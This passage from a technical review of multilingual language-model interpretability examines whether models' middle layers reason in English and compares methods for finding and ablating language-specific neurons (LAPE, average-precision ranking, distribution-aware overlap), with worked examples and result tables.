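Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make a stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They studied whole sentences instead of single words, in four newer models. They had each model continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared among the tokens decoded from the model's layers. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret, since Dutch shares words such as "water" with English.

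Nouns and verbs passed through English most often, while in Llama and Aya, grammatical words such as the French "du" and "le" rarely did. Schut and colleagues suggest that models trained on fewer languages rely more on English, and that smaller models may too. Aya fits the first explanation, since its developers trained it on 23 languages, but not the second, since it has the lowest figure despite having half as many weights as Llama.

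Zhao and colleagues proposed a three-stage account based on similar observations. They decoded every layer of Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B while the models processed questions in other languages. The tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers, more often English in the middle and non-English again at the end. On their account, the early layers extract the question's meaning and the middle layers solve it. In the middle layers, they propose, attention carries out the reasoning, largely in English, while the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge from several languages. The last layers then produce the answer in the language of the question.

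To test this, they switched off language neurons in one part of the model at a time. If a part handles a stage that English does not need, switching off its language neurons should lower scores mainly in other languages. The table shows the change in score, in points, for English and for the average of five other languages. In XLSum, the last test, the model summarizes news articles, and each summary is scored by its overlap with a reference summary.

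| What Zhao and colleagues switched off | Test | Vicuna: English / others | Mistral: English / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons, early layers | XQuAD | −0.5 / −7.9 | −0.9 / −7.4 |
| Language neurons, middle layers | XQuAD | −15.9 / −15.3 | −3.9 / −8.7 |
| Language neurons, middle layers | MGSM | −13.2 / −9.8 | −7.8 / −7.9 |
| Random neurons, middle layers | MGSM | −2.0 / −1.0 | −6.8 / −2.3 |
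| Language neurons, middle feed-forward blocks only | X-CSQA | −0.3 / −2.0 | −0.1 / −2.4 |
| Language neurons, last layers | XLSum | 0.0 / −1.1 | +0.3 / −1.5 |

The first stage has the best support, since the early layers matter much more for other languages than for English. The evidence for the last stage is weak, because scores on XLSum fall by only 1.1 to 1.5 points from an average of about 26. Damage to the middle layers hurts every language, at least in Vicuna, but this could be expected whether those layers reason in English or hold concepts that belong to no language. In Mistral, most of the loss in English maths also occurs when random neurons are switched off.

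These tests support a division into stages, but the claim that the middle stage runs in English is based on the decoded tokens. That claim is also not true of every model. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese Llama, a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, uses mainly Chinese for reasoning, whatever the language of the question.

### Why decoded tokens can mislead

The logit lens can only output tokens, and no token stands for a language-neutral concept, so the lens shows such a concept as the word with the closest output vector, whatever language that word is in. Wendler and colleagues expect the word to be English in Llama 2, because most of the training text is English.

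A made-up example with two dimensions shows the effect. The first number in each vector measures how strongly it expresses the concept of a flower, and the second measures language, with English negative and Chinese positive. The output vector for "flower" is (1.0, −0.5) and the one for 花 is (0.6, 0.5). A middle-layer vector of (5, 0) has no language component. It scores 5 for "flower" and 3 for 花, so if these are the only two tokens, English gets 88% of the probability. If the last layers then add 4 in the Chinese direction, the scores become 3 and 5, and Chinese gets 88%. Someone using the logit lens would see the model switch from English to Chinese, although it never represented anything in English.

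The language decoded from the middle layers depends on the model's training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. From layer 17 until layer 31, close to the end, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even for English text. In BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

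BLOOM's middle layers are nonetheless shared between languages. Wu and colleagues compared the vectors for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations, and subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences. In all the models they tested, including BLOOM, translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. So a model can represent the same meaning similarly in two languages even when the logit lens shows neither language.

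#### Three methods on the same vectors

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the choice of method changes the answer. They took middle-layer vectors from up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights and estimated the language of each vector in three ways. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction so that a middle-layer vector resembles a last-layer one. The third models the vectors for each language as a cluster and computes which cluster a new vector probably belongs to, without decoding tokens.

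On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the cluster method did. The tuned lens and the cluster method mostly favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the cluster method was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, the cluster method sometimes assigned a vector to a language other than that of the question, but almost never to English.

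The alternatives also have biases. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it could hide a real detour through English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clustering method builds its clusters from text in each language, so it may pick up traces of the input that play no part in solving the task. Bayazit and colleagues say their comparison cannot determine which method best reflects the model's computation, but it does mean that a percentage from the logit lens alone is weak evidence for how much a model works in English.

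#### Does steering settle it?

The best response from those who think the middle layers favor English is an experiment that does not decode those layers. Schut and colleagues steered models towards 72 target words, such as "animal", by adding one vector for the topic and another for the output language. They counted a success when the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than ones from sentences in the output language. They argue that the source of the vector would make little difference if the space were equally suited to all languages.

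These models were trained on far more English than any other language, so another possible explanation is that they represent the topic of an English sentence more accurately. An English vector would then be a less noisy estimate of a shared concept, and would work better even if the concept itself were language-neutral.

Wu and colleagues also found a smaller advantage for English, or none, when they steered sentiment. They steered Llama 3's continuations of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts towards positive or negative sentiment, using the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" or for the equivalent words in the text's language. The English words worked about as well as the native ones, and sometimes better. The two results may differ because sentiment is a broader target than a particular word. Both experiments show that steering the middle layers with a direction found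 in one language can change output in another.

### Separating the concept from the language

Activation patching can test more directly whether a model represents concept and language separately. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this to word translation in Llama 2 7B. In one example, the first prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second.

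If researchers copy the vector at any layer up to 11, the model still answers "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answers "lemon" in Italian. At later layers, it answers "book" in Italian. The model therefore encodes the output language in this vector a few layers before it encodes the concept, and researchers can change the language without changing the concept.

This result still allows for two explanations. The model might have one concept of a book, which it can express in any language. Or it might have a German version and a French version, with a separate procedure for translating each into Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues took vectors for the same concept from five prompts with different input and output languages. They averaged these and inserted the average at the word to be translated. (This is not the mean-patching described earlier.)

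If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average keeps the concept and blurs the language:

average = concept + (language₁ + … + language₅)/5

The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the average than with a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should have been unable to translate the average. Averaging over prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain did not come from averaging alone. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

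This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the middle layers simply hold English. English was not among the five input languages or the output languages, yet averaging the input languages' vectors improved the model's translations. The result still allows for a modest bias towards English, since an average of concepts that all lean towards English would lean that way too. The experiment also covers only simple concepts, most of which have an everyday word in every language. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

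Factual knowledge also seems to be shared. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) examines relations, which are types of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. Using only English prompts, it selects 3,000 neurons for each relation in a model with 7 billion weights. Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the model translates into English internally, but neurons for language-neutral facts would produce the same losses.

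#### Shared circuits in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude gives the opposite of "small" in different languages. The researchers followed how features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, influenced one another through the model. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. They triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

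The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used English, French and Chinese prompts, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active for all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Swapping the features for the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The "synonym" features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed, so the traced circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

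The features for largeness still often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depended more on additional features for producing a word in that language. This fits well with the third possibility, that the concepts are shared and English is the default for expressing them.

Models that reason at length before answering show a similar mixture. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracks how the correct answer rises in the logit-lens rankings across layers, and finds very similar paths across languages. In R1-Qwen-32B, the vectors for high-resource languages are closer to the English vectors than those for low-resource languages are. The paper interprets this as convergence on a route centred on English. But it compares the other languages only with English, so convergence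 on a neutral representation would look the same.

### How sharing grows with training and size

Most of these studies examine finished models. BLOOM's developers also published versions saved during training, which let researchers see when the sharing develops. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, ran BLOOM on 100 Bible verses in several languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each verse. They then computed two scores from the similarity between verses:

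language score = similarity of unrelated verses in the same language − similarity of unrelated verses in different languages

meaning score = similarity of translations of the same verse − similarity of unrelated verses in different languages

Suppose unrelated verses have a similarity of 0.6 within a language and 0.4 across languages, and translations have a similarity of 0.55. The language score is then 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) and the meaning score is 0.15 (0.55 − 0.4). Zeng and colleagues report that as training proceeds, activation patterns depend less on language and more on meaning. The same happens as models get larger, across versions of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion weights.

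Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the smallest of these models in more detail. At several points in training, they fitted a simple classifier to each layer to identify a token's language from its vector. After 1,000 steps, the classifiers worked well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to its earlier level in the last layers. Early in training, the model thus has information about language in every layer, and it later loses some of it in the layers that other studies find to be shared.

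They also looked for neurons tied to 200 word meanings, such as "house" or "earthquake". A neuron scores highly for a meaning if it is more active on sentences that contain that meaning than on sentences that do not. The team computed these scores separately for each language, then correlated them between languages across all neurons. The correlations were weak early in training and much stronger by step 400,000, although a divide between Latin and non-Latin scripts remained. The sentences were machine translations from English, which may make the languages look more alike than they are. But the team used the same sentences at every step, so the translation cannot explain the increase.

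Late in training, activating neurons selected from Spanish text made the model write coherently about the concept in English rather than in Spanish. The neurons evidently carry meaning not tied to Spanish. The switch may also mean that BLOOM defaulted to English, even though English makes up less than a third of its training data.

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the growth of sharing as compression, in which a model with limited capacity lacks room for a separate neuron for each of "house", "casa" and "Haus". This fits the changes during training, but it does not easily explain why larger models share more, since they have more room for separate copies. Anthropic also found that shared circuitry increases with scale, and the increase was especially clear in its comparison for languages with different alphabets. Larger models may share more because they are better at finding what translations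 have in common.

Neurons that serve a single language still matter. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that, in one Llama model, training only the neurons exclusive to one language raised accuracy on MGSM by an average of 4.0 points over five languages, while training randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.6.

The timing of these changes differs between models and methods. Bayazit and colleagues followed Apertus and the English-centred OLMo 2 through training on up to 4 trillion tokens. In Apertus, the estimates changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, mostly in the late layers. In OLMo 2, the cluster method separated the languages from the first saved version, but the decoded language did not settle until 20% to 30% of the way through. The two methods seldom agreed on a vector's main language at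 any stage in either model.

How a model represents a concept can depend on which languages it learned, even when many languages share that concept. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with matched models trained on English and one other language. Across 32 comparisons, the arrangement of English concepts relative to one another differed more between English-only and bilingual models than between separate English-only training runs. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers, where it should have been smallest if those layers were fully language-neutral.

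## Selecting the neurons tied to a language

Most methods for selecting language neurons use only recorded activations. They score every neuron by how much its behavior differs across languages and keep the neurons with the most extreme scores. But the methods define this difference in various ways, so their lists for the same model can have little in common.

### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues select neurons by LAPE in five steps:

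1. Run the model on text in each language and record the neuron's firing rate pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which its gate activation is above zero.
2. Divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates in all languages, so that the resulting shares add up to 1: qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + …).
3. Compute the entropy of these shares: LAPE = −Σ qₖ · ln qₖ.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.
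5. Discard any neuron whose firing rate is below a minimum in every language.

Here is the calculation for three made-up neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | Rate in Hindi | Rate in English | Rate in French | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |

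Neuron A fires on 60% of Hindi tokens and rarely on tokens in the other two languages, so its entropy is low. Neuron B fires on about half the tokens in each language, so its entropy is close to ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three languages. LAPE would keep A and reject B.

Neuron C fires a hundred times less often than A in every language. Dividing by the sum removes this difference, so C gets the same entropy as A, even though it fires on only six Hindi tokens in a thousand. The minimum firing rate excludes such neurons. Tang and colleagues pool the firing rates of all neurons in all languages and set the minimum at the 95th percentile. For Llama 2 70B, this gives the threshold of 0.515 mentioned earlier, which A passes but C does not.

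The minimum also excludes some neurons that a researcher might want. A neuron with rates of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.02 is about as selective as A, but LAPE discards it in Llama 2 70B.

The order of the last two steps matters too. If the ranking comes first, neurons like C can fill much of the lowest 1%, and discarding them leaves a much shorter list. Tang and colleagues describe the ranking first, but they probably applied the minimum before ranking, because the roughly 23,000 neurons they report for Llama 2 70B are a full 1% of its 2.29 million. Gurgurov and colleagues, who use the same method, describe applying the minimum first.

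The minimum rate also determines which languages a selected neuron belongs to. With a minimum of 51.5%, a neuron that fires on 60% of Spanish tokens and 55% of French tokens belongs to both languages. If it fired on 50% of French tokens, it would belong only to Spanish.

### What LAPE selects

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to several models. The table shows the number of neurons tied to each language. The figures for the two smaller models are sums of the counts for each layer. BLOOM has no Japanese figure because its developers did not train it on Japanese.

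| Language | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 95 | 445 |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 583 | 653 |
| French | 6,082 | 1,022 | 680 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 838 | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 836 | 551 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 1,068 | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 582 | – |

English has the fewest neurons in all three models, even in BLOOM, whose training text is more balanced. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. But the amount of training text does not explain the other languages' counts well. Indonesian has the least training text in both model families and the most neurons in two of the three models. Vietnamese has the next least training text, but its neuron counts are unremarkable.

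The totals don't measure how specialised a model is, because LAPE always selects 1% of the neurons. Even if a model had no language neurons, LAPE would still select the 1% that came closest to being language neurons.

The per-language counts for Llama 2 70B add up to about 34,500 but cover only 23,000 distinct neurons, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. The 25% overlap between Chinese and Japanese amounts to roughly 1,300 neurons. In Llama 2 7B the average is slightly lower, at 1.4 languages per neuron, so the counts do not support the conclusion Tang and colleagues draw from their ablation results, that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language.

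### What LAPE misses

LAPE's results depend on which languages are in the study, as the high count for Tibetan suggested. If a researcher added Marathi and Nepali to the three languages above, neuron A might fire on 60% of their tokens too, because both use the same script as Hindi. Its entropy would then rise from 0.37 to 1.23, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five languages. The neuron might no longer be selected, although its response to Hindi has not changed.

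Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE is relative in this way and cannot be used with a single language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out the same weakness in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They ran LAPE on two sets of languages, the seven in the table above and a set of English and nine South Asian languages. A "Hindi neuron" selected using the second set has to respond differently to Hindi than to Marathi, Urdu and Punjabi. One selected using a set without any related languages might respond to all four.

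LAPE also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron's gate activation is always positive and averages 3.0 on Hindi text and 0.5 on English and French. The neuron fires on every token, so its entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three languages, even though its activation value alone could be enough to recognise Hindi.

Tang and colleagues tested a variant that uses average activations instead of firing rates. This would lower the example neuron's entropy to 0.74. But averages can be negative, and entropy is not defined for negative shares. In their tests, ablating the neurons the variant selected also affected other languages more than ablating those LAPE selected.

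LAPE can also miss neurons that fire unusually rarely in one language, like those mentioned earlier for English. For example, a neuron that fires on 5% of English tokens and 90% of tokens in six other languages separates English from the rest very well, but its entropy is 1.83, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

### Ranking neurons by how well they classify text

Kojima and colleagues treat each neuron as a simple classifier. To find neurons tied to French, they run the model on 500 texts in each of six languages and average each neuron's output over all the tokens of each text. For each neuron, they then rank the 3,000 texts by this average and check whether the French ones come first.

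The score is average precision. For each French text in the ranking, one computes the share of texts up to and including it that are French, then averages these shares. Suppose two of six texts are French, and they come first and third. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. If they came first and second, it would be 1. If they came fifth and sixth, the shares would be 1/5 and 2/6, and the average precision would be 0.27.

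With 500 French texts out of 3,000, a neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17. A neuron whose value is lower on every French text than on any other text gets the lowest possible score, about 0.09, but it identifies French as reliably as a neuron with a score of 1. Kojima and colleagues therefore keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. They adapted their method from earlier work by others on finding neurons that respond to particular words, which kept only the highest-scoring neurons and used each neuron's largest value in a text. Kojima and colleagues use the average value instead, because a language, unlike a particular word, is present in every token.

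This ranking avoids two of LAPE's weaknesses. A neuron whose activation is always positive but much higher on Hindi text gets a perfect score for Hindi, and a neuron that is quiet only on English text gets one of the lowest scores for English. The method also needs far less text than Tang and colleagues used.

But this scoring method is poorly suited to finding neurons that two languages share. If a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish text and inactive on everything else, the French and Spanish texts are mixed together at the top of its ranking. About half of those texts are French, so the neuron scores about 0.5 for French, well below a neuron that is active only on French. One of the paper's main findings is that any two languages share less than 5% of their neurons in XGLM 564M, a small multilingual model. This low overlap is at least partly a result of the scoring.

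The overlaps in XGLM also don't match how closely the languages are related. French and Chinese share the most neurons, 93 out of 2,000, while French and Spanish share 57 and Chinese and Japanese only 27. One possible reason is that a neuron counts as shared even if it responds to two languages in opposite ways. For example, a neuron with high values on French and low values on Chinese can be in the top group for French and the bottom group for Chinese. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese overlap more than other pairs, but Kojima and colleagues note that this is not true of every model.

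The choice of languages still affects which neurons are selected, since a French neuron is one that separates French from the other five languages in the study. Because each language gets exactly 2,000 neurons, the counts cannot show that a model has more neurons tied to one language than to another.

### A high threshold instead of a comparison

Mondal and colleagues count how often each neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile of activations, then select the neurons that exceed it most often in the target language. They wanted a method that would not depend on the set of languages or use zero as the threshold for counting a neuron as active.

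The paper defines this percentile in two ways. Its formula uses the 90th percentile of the neuron's own activations in that language, which every neuron exceeds on about 10% of inputs, so all neurons would get the same score. The text describes the 90th percentile of the overall distribution of activations, which gives all neurons a common threshold, so they can be ranked.

Suppose the common threshold is 1.5. A neuron that exceeds it on 70% of Hindi tokens would rank high for Hindi, even if it also exceeded it on 70% of English tokens and 70% of French ones. The ranking no longer depends on which other languages are in the study, because the method no longer compares languages. It finds neurons that are strongly active on Hindi text, and some of these are probably active on any text.

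Mondal and colleagues found that the neurons this rule selects in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B are largely different from those that LAPE selects. This is unsurprising because a neuron that is strongly active in every language can rank high under this rule but low under LAPE. Tang and colleagues had already tried a similar rule, which selects any neuron that fires on more than 95% of tokens in a language. Ablating those neurons did not produce clear language-specific damage.

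### Adding a reward for frequent firing

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, kept the entropy score but wanted to include more neurons that several languages share. They subtract a term that grows with the neuron's highest firing rate:

score = −Σ qₖ · ln qₖ − λ · (highest pₖ)

As in LAPE, the lowest scores are best. λ sets the weight of the new term, and the method chooses it automatically to keep neurons that are active in every language from being selected as language neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* obtained a λ of 0.341 for Llama 3.1 8B this way. With that value, neuron A in the example above scores 0.37 − 0.341 × 0.60, or about 0.16. Neuron C stays at about 0.37 because it hardly ever fires, so the new score separates the two without a minimum firing rate.

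After selecting the lowest 1%, Zhang and colleagues count the languages in which each neuron's rate is among the top 5% of all rates. They call a neuron language-specific if it meets this threshold in one language, language-related if it does so in several but not all, and general if it does so in every language.

The new term is too small to change the ranking of widely shared neurons much. A neuron that fires equally often in two languages and never in others has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language. The new term changes the score by only 0.341, even for a neuron that fires on every token. The score therefore still favours neurons that fire in few languages, and the separate category for shared neurons is probably the more useful change.

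Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-weight models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics in ten languages. They recorded activations on answers to maths problems rather than on general text. In one model, MistralMathOctopus, English had 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, while the other nine languages averaged 613 and 2,006. These figures imply more than 5,500 language-specific neurons in total, over 1% of the roughly 459,000 neurons in a model of this design, so they do not fit the stated procedure exactly. They are more reliable for comparing English with the other languages than as exact counts.

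The selection was fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it on a second set of maths word problems, the overlap was 80.7% for language-specific neurons and 92.3% for language-related ones. Because both sets contain only maths word problems, the same neurons might not be selected using news articles or conversation.

Counting shared neurons separately made an effect of further training visible. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give answers in Chinese and German that better matched its English ones. For these two languages, the number of language-specific neurons fell by an average of 37, while the number of language-related neurons, which are the shared ones, rose by 232. The changes were similar in the languages left out of this training, with a fall of 36 and a rise of 205. Accuracy on MGSM also rose in most of those languages. They may have benefited through shared neurons,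 but the counts do not show that the new shared neurons caused the improvement.

### Comparing whole distributions

A method published in September 2026, in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compares a neuron's full distributions of values. It builds a histogram of the neuron's gate activations in each language, then measures how much the histograms for each pair of languages overlap:

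S(k, m) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of the activation value v in language k, not a firing rate. The overlap S is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 3 standard deviations apart, S is about 0.13.

The method next divides the languages into two groups. For each possible division, of which there are 63 for seven languages, it finds the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. It chooses the division for which this largest overlap is smallest. Suppose that for some neuron, Hindi has an overlap of 0.13 with English and 0.20 with French, while English and French have an overlap of 0.85. Putting Hindi on its own gives a largest overlap of 0.20. Any other division separates English from French and gives 0.85, so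 the method puts Hindi on its own.

The method selects the neuron if this number is below a threshold set from the lowest 1% of values across all neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B the threshold is 0.40, which corresponds to two normal distributions about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The method assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group. It is a single-language neuron if that group has one language and a multi-language neuron if the group has more.

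The details of the calculation have little effect on which neurons are selected. Using 50 to 800 bins per histogram gives almost the same neurons as the 400 bins in the main experiments, as do several other measures of how much two distributions differ, provided they do not depend on the scale of the activations. Dividing the languages into only two groups could hide neurons with three distinct levels of activity, but a further division met the same threshold for only 50 of the 3,626 neurons selected in Llama 3.1 8B.

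The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of two entropy-based methods on the same model and languages. Here each LAPE neuron is counted under only one language.

| Language | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues: language-specific | Distribution-aware: single-language | Distribution-aware: multi-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 28 | 188 | 76 |
| Chinese | 715 | 107 | 27 | 376 |
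| French | 822 | 481 | 780 | 198 |
| Spanish | 619 | 318 | 616 | 220 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 105 | 199 | 148 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 540 | 915 | 84 |
| Japanese | 871 | 235 | 247 | 371 |

LAPE and the distribution-aware method select similar numbers of neurons for French, Spanish and Indonesian. But only 989 neurons are on both LAPE's list of 4,587 and the list of 2,972 single-language neurons. That is far more than the 30 or so that would match by chance, though two thirds of the single-language neurons are not on LAPE's list.

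#### Neurons that are quiet on English text

The methods differ most on English. In Llama 3.1 8B, 70% of the 188 single-language neurons for English have a negative average on English text. The share is 72% in SmolLM3 3B and 63% in Qwen3 4B. For the other six languages, it never exceeds 9%.

Gate activations cannot fall below about −0.28, so a negative average means the neuron is mostly off. The English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other languages. Many of them therefore seem to signal that a text is *not* in English. This would make sense in a model trained mostly on English, where another language is the exception that has to be marked.

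Such neurons partly explain LAPE's low English count. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that English shares its neurons with nearly all the other languages, so their method classes these neurons as general. Both explanations could be true, but neurons that mark text as non-English would be easy to mistake for general ones, since they are active in almost every language.

The distribution-aware paper overstates the case in saying that methods based on positive firing rates cannot detect these neurons at all. A neuron that is usually off for English and on for six other languages has a much lower firing rate for English. Entropy hides this difference, but a score for unusually low rates could detect it. Firing rates do fail when a neuron is positive in every language, or negative in every language, and its values differ only in size.

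#### Neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese

In Llama 3.1 8B, the distribution-aware method finds only 27 neurons tied to Chinese alone, while LAPE finds 715. It finds another 376 that Chinese shares with other languages, including 232 shared only with Japanese. This means 93% of the neurons it ties to Chinese are shared, compared with 88% in SmolLM3 3B and 83% in Qwen3 4B.

This result depends on the study including Japanese. Without it, those 232 neurons would count as Chinese-only, and the shared portion would fall from 93% to about 36% if nothing else changed. The finding is best read as showing that most neurons that mark Chinese also mark Japanese, not that Chinese has almost no distinctive neurons in the model.

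Adding a related language does less harm here than it does with LAPE. If Marathi is added to the study, a neuron that responds to both Hindi and Marathi becomes a multi-language neuron, whereas LAPE may drop it. But because this method assigns a neuron to the smaller group, the label still depends on which languages are in the study. Suppose a neuron is active on European languages but not on Chinese or Japanese. In a study with five European languages, Chinese and Japanese are the smaller group, so the method labels it a Chinese–Japanese neuron. In a study with two European languages and five Asian ones that behave like Chinese and Japanese, it would label the same neuron European.

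### Choosing a method

LAPE is well suited to comparison with earlier work because most later studies use it or report it as a baseline. It also takes little computation, since it needs only one count per neuron and language. This makes it a good way to find neurons that switch on for a language other than English. The set of languages compared should include close relatives of the target language if the aim is to find neurons specific to it, and should leave them out if neurons for the whole group would do. LAPE should be applied to gate activations, not gated products.

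The ranking that Kojima and colleagues use works well when the collection of text is small or when each language needs the same number of neurons. It also covers neurons that are quiet on the target language, and it can include the outputs of attention matrices. It should not be used to support claims about how much languages overlap.

For finding neurons that several languages share, the categories of Zhang and colleagues are a small addition to LAPE. The distribution-aware method is stricter, assigning 129 neurons to the French–Spanish pair in Llama 3.1 8B where theirs assigns 467. It is the better choice for studying English or differences in strength. With 400 bins and seven languages, it stores about 1.3 billion counts for that model, although 50 bins would work nearly as well. So far, the evidence for it comes from gated models.

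Mondal and colleagues' 90th-percentile rule is useful for finding neurons that are strongly active on text in one language, for instance when there are no suitable languages to compare it with. But without a comparison, there is little reason to call these neurons language neurons.

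## Testing whether the selected neurons matter

A neuron can be active mainly on French text without helping the model process French. Later layers may not use its output, or other neurons may do the same work. Recorded activations cannot rule this out, so researchers ablate the selected neurons and measure how much worse the model performs in French and in other languages. The results depend on the value they substitute for each neuron's activation and on the ability they test.

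### Zero ablation and mean-patching

Zero ablation sets a neuron's gate activation to zero. This makes the gated product zero too, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zeroing can push activations outside the range the model normally produces, which could cause damage unrelated to language.

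Mean-patching replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the other languages rather than with zero. For many neurons, this should make little difference. The French neurons that the distribution-aware method selects in Llama 3.1 8B average 1.13 on French text and −0.03 on other text, so the two replacement values are almost the same. But most of the English neurons are near zero on English text and active on other text. Zeroing them on English text therefore changes their activations very little, while mean-patching raises them by an average of 0.64.

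*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the two interventions. The table shows how much each one raises Llama 3.1 8B's average NLL on Wikipedia text in the target language.

| Language | LAPE neurons, zeroed | LAPE neurons, mean-patched | Distribution-aware neurons, zeroed | Distribution-aware neurons, mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
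| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

As expected, zeroing the 188 distribution-aware neurons for English barely changes perplexity, while mean-patching them multiplies it by more than four. The paper describes the two interventions as giving similar results for the other languages, but mean-patching does about 4 and 11 times as much damage as zeroing for French and Spanish respectively. The averages above cannot explain this. A likely cause is a few neurons that are quiet on Spanish but active on other languages, since mean-patching switches such neurons on and zeroing leaves them quiet. About 2% of the Spanish neurons,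 or roughly a dozen, have a negative average on Spanish text.

Mean-patching therefore removes the signal that a text is Spanish and also inserts activity typical of other languages, which may make the model predict words in the wrong language. A large effect shows that the neurons influence how the model handles Spanish, but not that the model depends on their being active. For English, it mostly depends on their being inactive.

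#### Is zero low enough?

Mondal and colleagues question zero ablation for another reason. Activations can be negative, so zero may lie in the middle of a neuron's range. They tried a lower value, the 10th percentile of the neuron's activations in the target language. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English task data, then overwrote the activations of the target language's neurons while the models answered questions in that language. The table shows the percentage of XQuAD answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

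| Model and language | No change | LAPE neurons: zero | LAPE neurons: 10th percentile | 90th-percentile rule: zero | 90th-percentile rule: 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
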